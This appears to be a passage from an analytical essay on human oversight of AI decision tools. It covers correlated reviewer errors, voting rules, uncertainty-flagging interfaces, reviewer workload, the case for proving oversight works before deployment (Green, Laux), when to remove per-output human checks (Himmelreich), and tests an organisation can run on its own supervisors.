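A second reviewer can make up for gaps in the first reviewer's knowledge if their gaps differ. If each reviewer misses 40% of wrong outputs, 16% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 40% do when they misunderstand the tool in the same way and miss the same outputs. In general, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 40% and *r* at 0.5, both miss 28%.

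The organisation must also decide what to do when reviewers disagree. The table is based on a hypothetical tool that gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. Each reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones, the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and every rejected decision is reversed.

| Who can reject an output | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors left |
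|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Either of two reviewers | 80 | 1,805 | 1,885 |
| Two reviewers who both agree | 320 | 95 | 415 |
| A majority of three reviewers | 176 | 266 | 442 |

One such reviewer makes the results worse, but two who must agree to reject an output make them better, because they rarely reject the same correct output by chance. If either can reject alone, they catch more wrong outputs than under any other arrangement, but they also reject many correct ones. That rule would still be better than requiring agreement if missing a wrong output did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. If the reviewers always made the same mistakes, every arrangement with a reviewer would leave 1,150 errors.

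The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match for some biometric systems. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that the draft law gave no reason for choosing two. Laux recommends adding a third person if the aim is better judgement, because two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their opinions. In the example above, though, two people do slightly better than three, because the main problem there is wrongly rejected outputs. Laux also warns that groups can amplify their members' errors, and no voting rule can prevent this if everyone believes the same thing.

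Two reviewers may also each assume that the other is checking carefully. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their template to a hiring tool with two official overseers. An organisation can make reviewers more independent by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second and giving the second a source the tool doesn't use, such as a recent photograph of a proposed target. It can test their independence by giving both the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 40, about 16 shared misses would suggest that they err independently, while close to 40 would suggest that they tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

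### Interfaces, time and authority

An interface that shows how uncertain a tool is about each output can help supervisors choose which outputs to review. Suppose a tool marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, including 30 of its 50 errors. A supervisor with the same hit rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 10% who reviews only those 100 catches 18 errors and introduces 7, leaving 39. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave 115. The supervisor does better without knowing more because 30% of the marked outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs.

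The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 20 errors, about which the tool was confident. Shankar, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, objects to using a low confidence score from the AI to trigger human review. Such a review isn't independent of the system it is supposed to check. A tool can become less accurate over time without becoming less confident, so staff also need to review a random sample of its confident outputs. The organisation should check that the tool is right nine times out of ten on the organisation's own cases when it reports 90% certainty, because the provider may have set the scale using a different mix of cases.

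In the heart-sound experiment, results did not improve overall when people had to judge a case before seeing the tool's answer, which is another common proposal. Some supervisors may need more time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people experienced the work, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

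A manager can at least work out whether a reviewer's caseload is possible. If a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer can do 20 an hour, and someone who has to do 60 will skip most of the checking however well they understand the tool. The ICO recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It also suggests preparing an alternative, such as manual processing, for when a reviewer finds a problem that casts doubt on the whole system. Without an alternative, a radiologist who suspects at midnight that the tool has failed may have to choose between rejecting outputs one at a time and stopping the department's work.

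Organisations can also remove penalties for disagreeing, such as extra forms that only people who reject an output have to fill in. This makes it easier for supervisors to act on their doubts, but if they can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones, they will reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

### Proving that oversight works first

Most of these measures come after an organisation has chosen its tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that the decision to use the tool should depend on these measures. On this view, an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve the algorithm or, if it can't, stop using it.

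Green gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the score's errors and said that the score could inform some parts of a sentence but not determine them. Green finds this contradictory because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case it needs a better safeguard than a judge who may not notice its influence.

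According to Laux, Green would instead require a public agency to write a report justifying the algorithm and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. If no such evidence existed, the agency would have to produce it by testing people and the algorithm together. The agency would have to prove its case before anyone came to harm.

Laux supports this and adds an idea from democratic theory, *institutionalised distrust*. Democracies hold elections and let courts review decisions partly because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and people can trust the system more because it doesn't depend on every official being competent and honest. Laux would design AI oversight on the assumption that overseers may have the same faults. Agencies would publish the results of tests on their overseers, people could appeal against decisions, and outside auditors would rotate so that they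 don't depend on one developer for work. These principles can conflict, since rotating auditors also means losing their useful experience.

A convincing trial would give the agency's own staff a normal workload and compare how well the staff alone, the tool alone, and the two together handle the same kinds of case.

Such a trial can still mislead, because the provider may update the tool a month later and staff who did well at first may lose their skills. The agency would therefore have to repeat the trial. Laux adds that tests need an agreed standard of success, which is easier to find for deaths and injuries than for fairness. Testing also delays any benefits the tool would bring. A small agency may have too few cases for a clear answer, so several agencies might need to run one trial together.

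### Removing the human check

If a trial shows that supervisors make a tool's results worse and nobody can correct this, the organisation could stop asking them to check each output. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that decision makers who know the limits of their own judgement should commit in advance to following the AI, because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow its advice least when it would help them most. If that is right, telling supervisors to override only when they feel sure won't solve the problem, because they will feel sure about difficult cases that they have mistaken for easy ones.

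Several findings support removing the human check, because in these cases it added errors or unfairness. In a study by Goh and colleagues, doctors using a language model did worse than the model alone. Green cites evidence that US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which has led to more people in detention. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

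However, a tool can make fewer errors alone than with a supervisor and still do more harm, because some errors are more serious than others. In the first section's example, the supervisor caught 30 wrong outputs and wrongly rejected 95 correct ones. The check was worthwhile if missing a wrong output did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one (95 ÷ 30). Missing a bleed in the brain is almost certainly that much more harmful than doing an unnecessary second scan.

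A trial can also miss very rare errors. If a tool makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not including one. Its results could therefore favour removing the supervisor, even though the trial never tested whether the supervisor would have prevented the disaster. People are also poor at noticing rare events, which supports the case for removal, but some disastrous outputs are easy to recognise, such as a dose 100 times too large. An automatic limit might catch many of those as well.

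Supervisors also have information that the tool lacks. An agency could ask staff to follow the score unless they know a relevant fact that wasn't in the software's data, such as that a child's dangerous father is in jail. A general feeling that the score is wrong wouldn't count. The agency would have to test this rule too, because someone who wants to override a score can usually find a fact to justify it.

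Any commitment to follow a tool should end when the tool is no longer reliable enough to justify it. If the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had committed to following their tool, they would have got all of the last ten recordings wrong. Central monitoring is therefore more important when supervisors don't check each case. The organisation also needs people who can take over, and they will need regular practice without the tool, as the World Economic Forum article recommends for all overseers.

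Accountability can be an argument for or against requiring a person to approve each output. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to have considered their case, and the law sometimes gives them that right. But Green argues that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to frontline staff who have little control over it. If nobody has to approve each output, those leaders can't use a caseworker's approval to deflect blame. An appeal to a person only partly replaces a check beforehand, because it comes after the harm and many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal.

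The need for public acceptance may also delay removing human reviewers where doing so would improve accuracy. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. Laux distrusts overseers but does not want to end human control. An organisation can stop checking every output and still let people monitor the tool, hear appeals and switch it off.

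The case for removal is strongest where errors are common enough to measure, similar in seriousness and discovered quickly, as when software sorts duplicate invoices. It is much weaker in child protection, where a serious mistake may stay hidden for years and a caller may have told the screener something that no database contains.

### Checks an organisation can run on itself

An organisation can find gaps in its supervisors' knowledge by testing them on past cases for which it knows both the right answer and the tool's output.

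| What supervisors do | What they may lack if they do badly |
|---|---|
| Judge cases without the tool | Task knowledge |
| Pick out the cases in which the tool is likely to be wrong, before seeing its outputs | Reliability knowledge |
| Predict how the tool will respond to a changed input or setting | System knowledge |
| Review the tool's outputs with plenty of time | The ability to use what they know when the tool disagrees |
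| Review planted errors during a normal shift | Time, attention or the freedom to override |

Comparing the results shows which remedy to try. A team that catches 80% of wrong outputs in a quiet room but 40% on a normal shift probably needs fewer cases or better working conditions rather than another course. If supervisors judge 90% of cases correctly without the tool but accept half of its wrong outputs, they are deferring to it. The organisation could then tell half of them about the tool's main weakness and see whether that half catches more errors than the rest.

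Managers should take some tests too. They can report an invented fault through the normal channel and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can change the tool, and they can rehearse switching the tool off for an hour. They can also ask the engineers how supervisors use the tool and compare the answers with what the supervisors say. The Patriot Project Office would have failed the last test because it didn't know how long crews were running their missile batteries.

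The organisation should repeat the tests after every major update and include people who joined after the tool arrived, since they may never have done the job without it.
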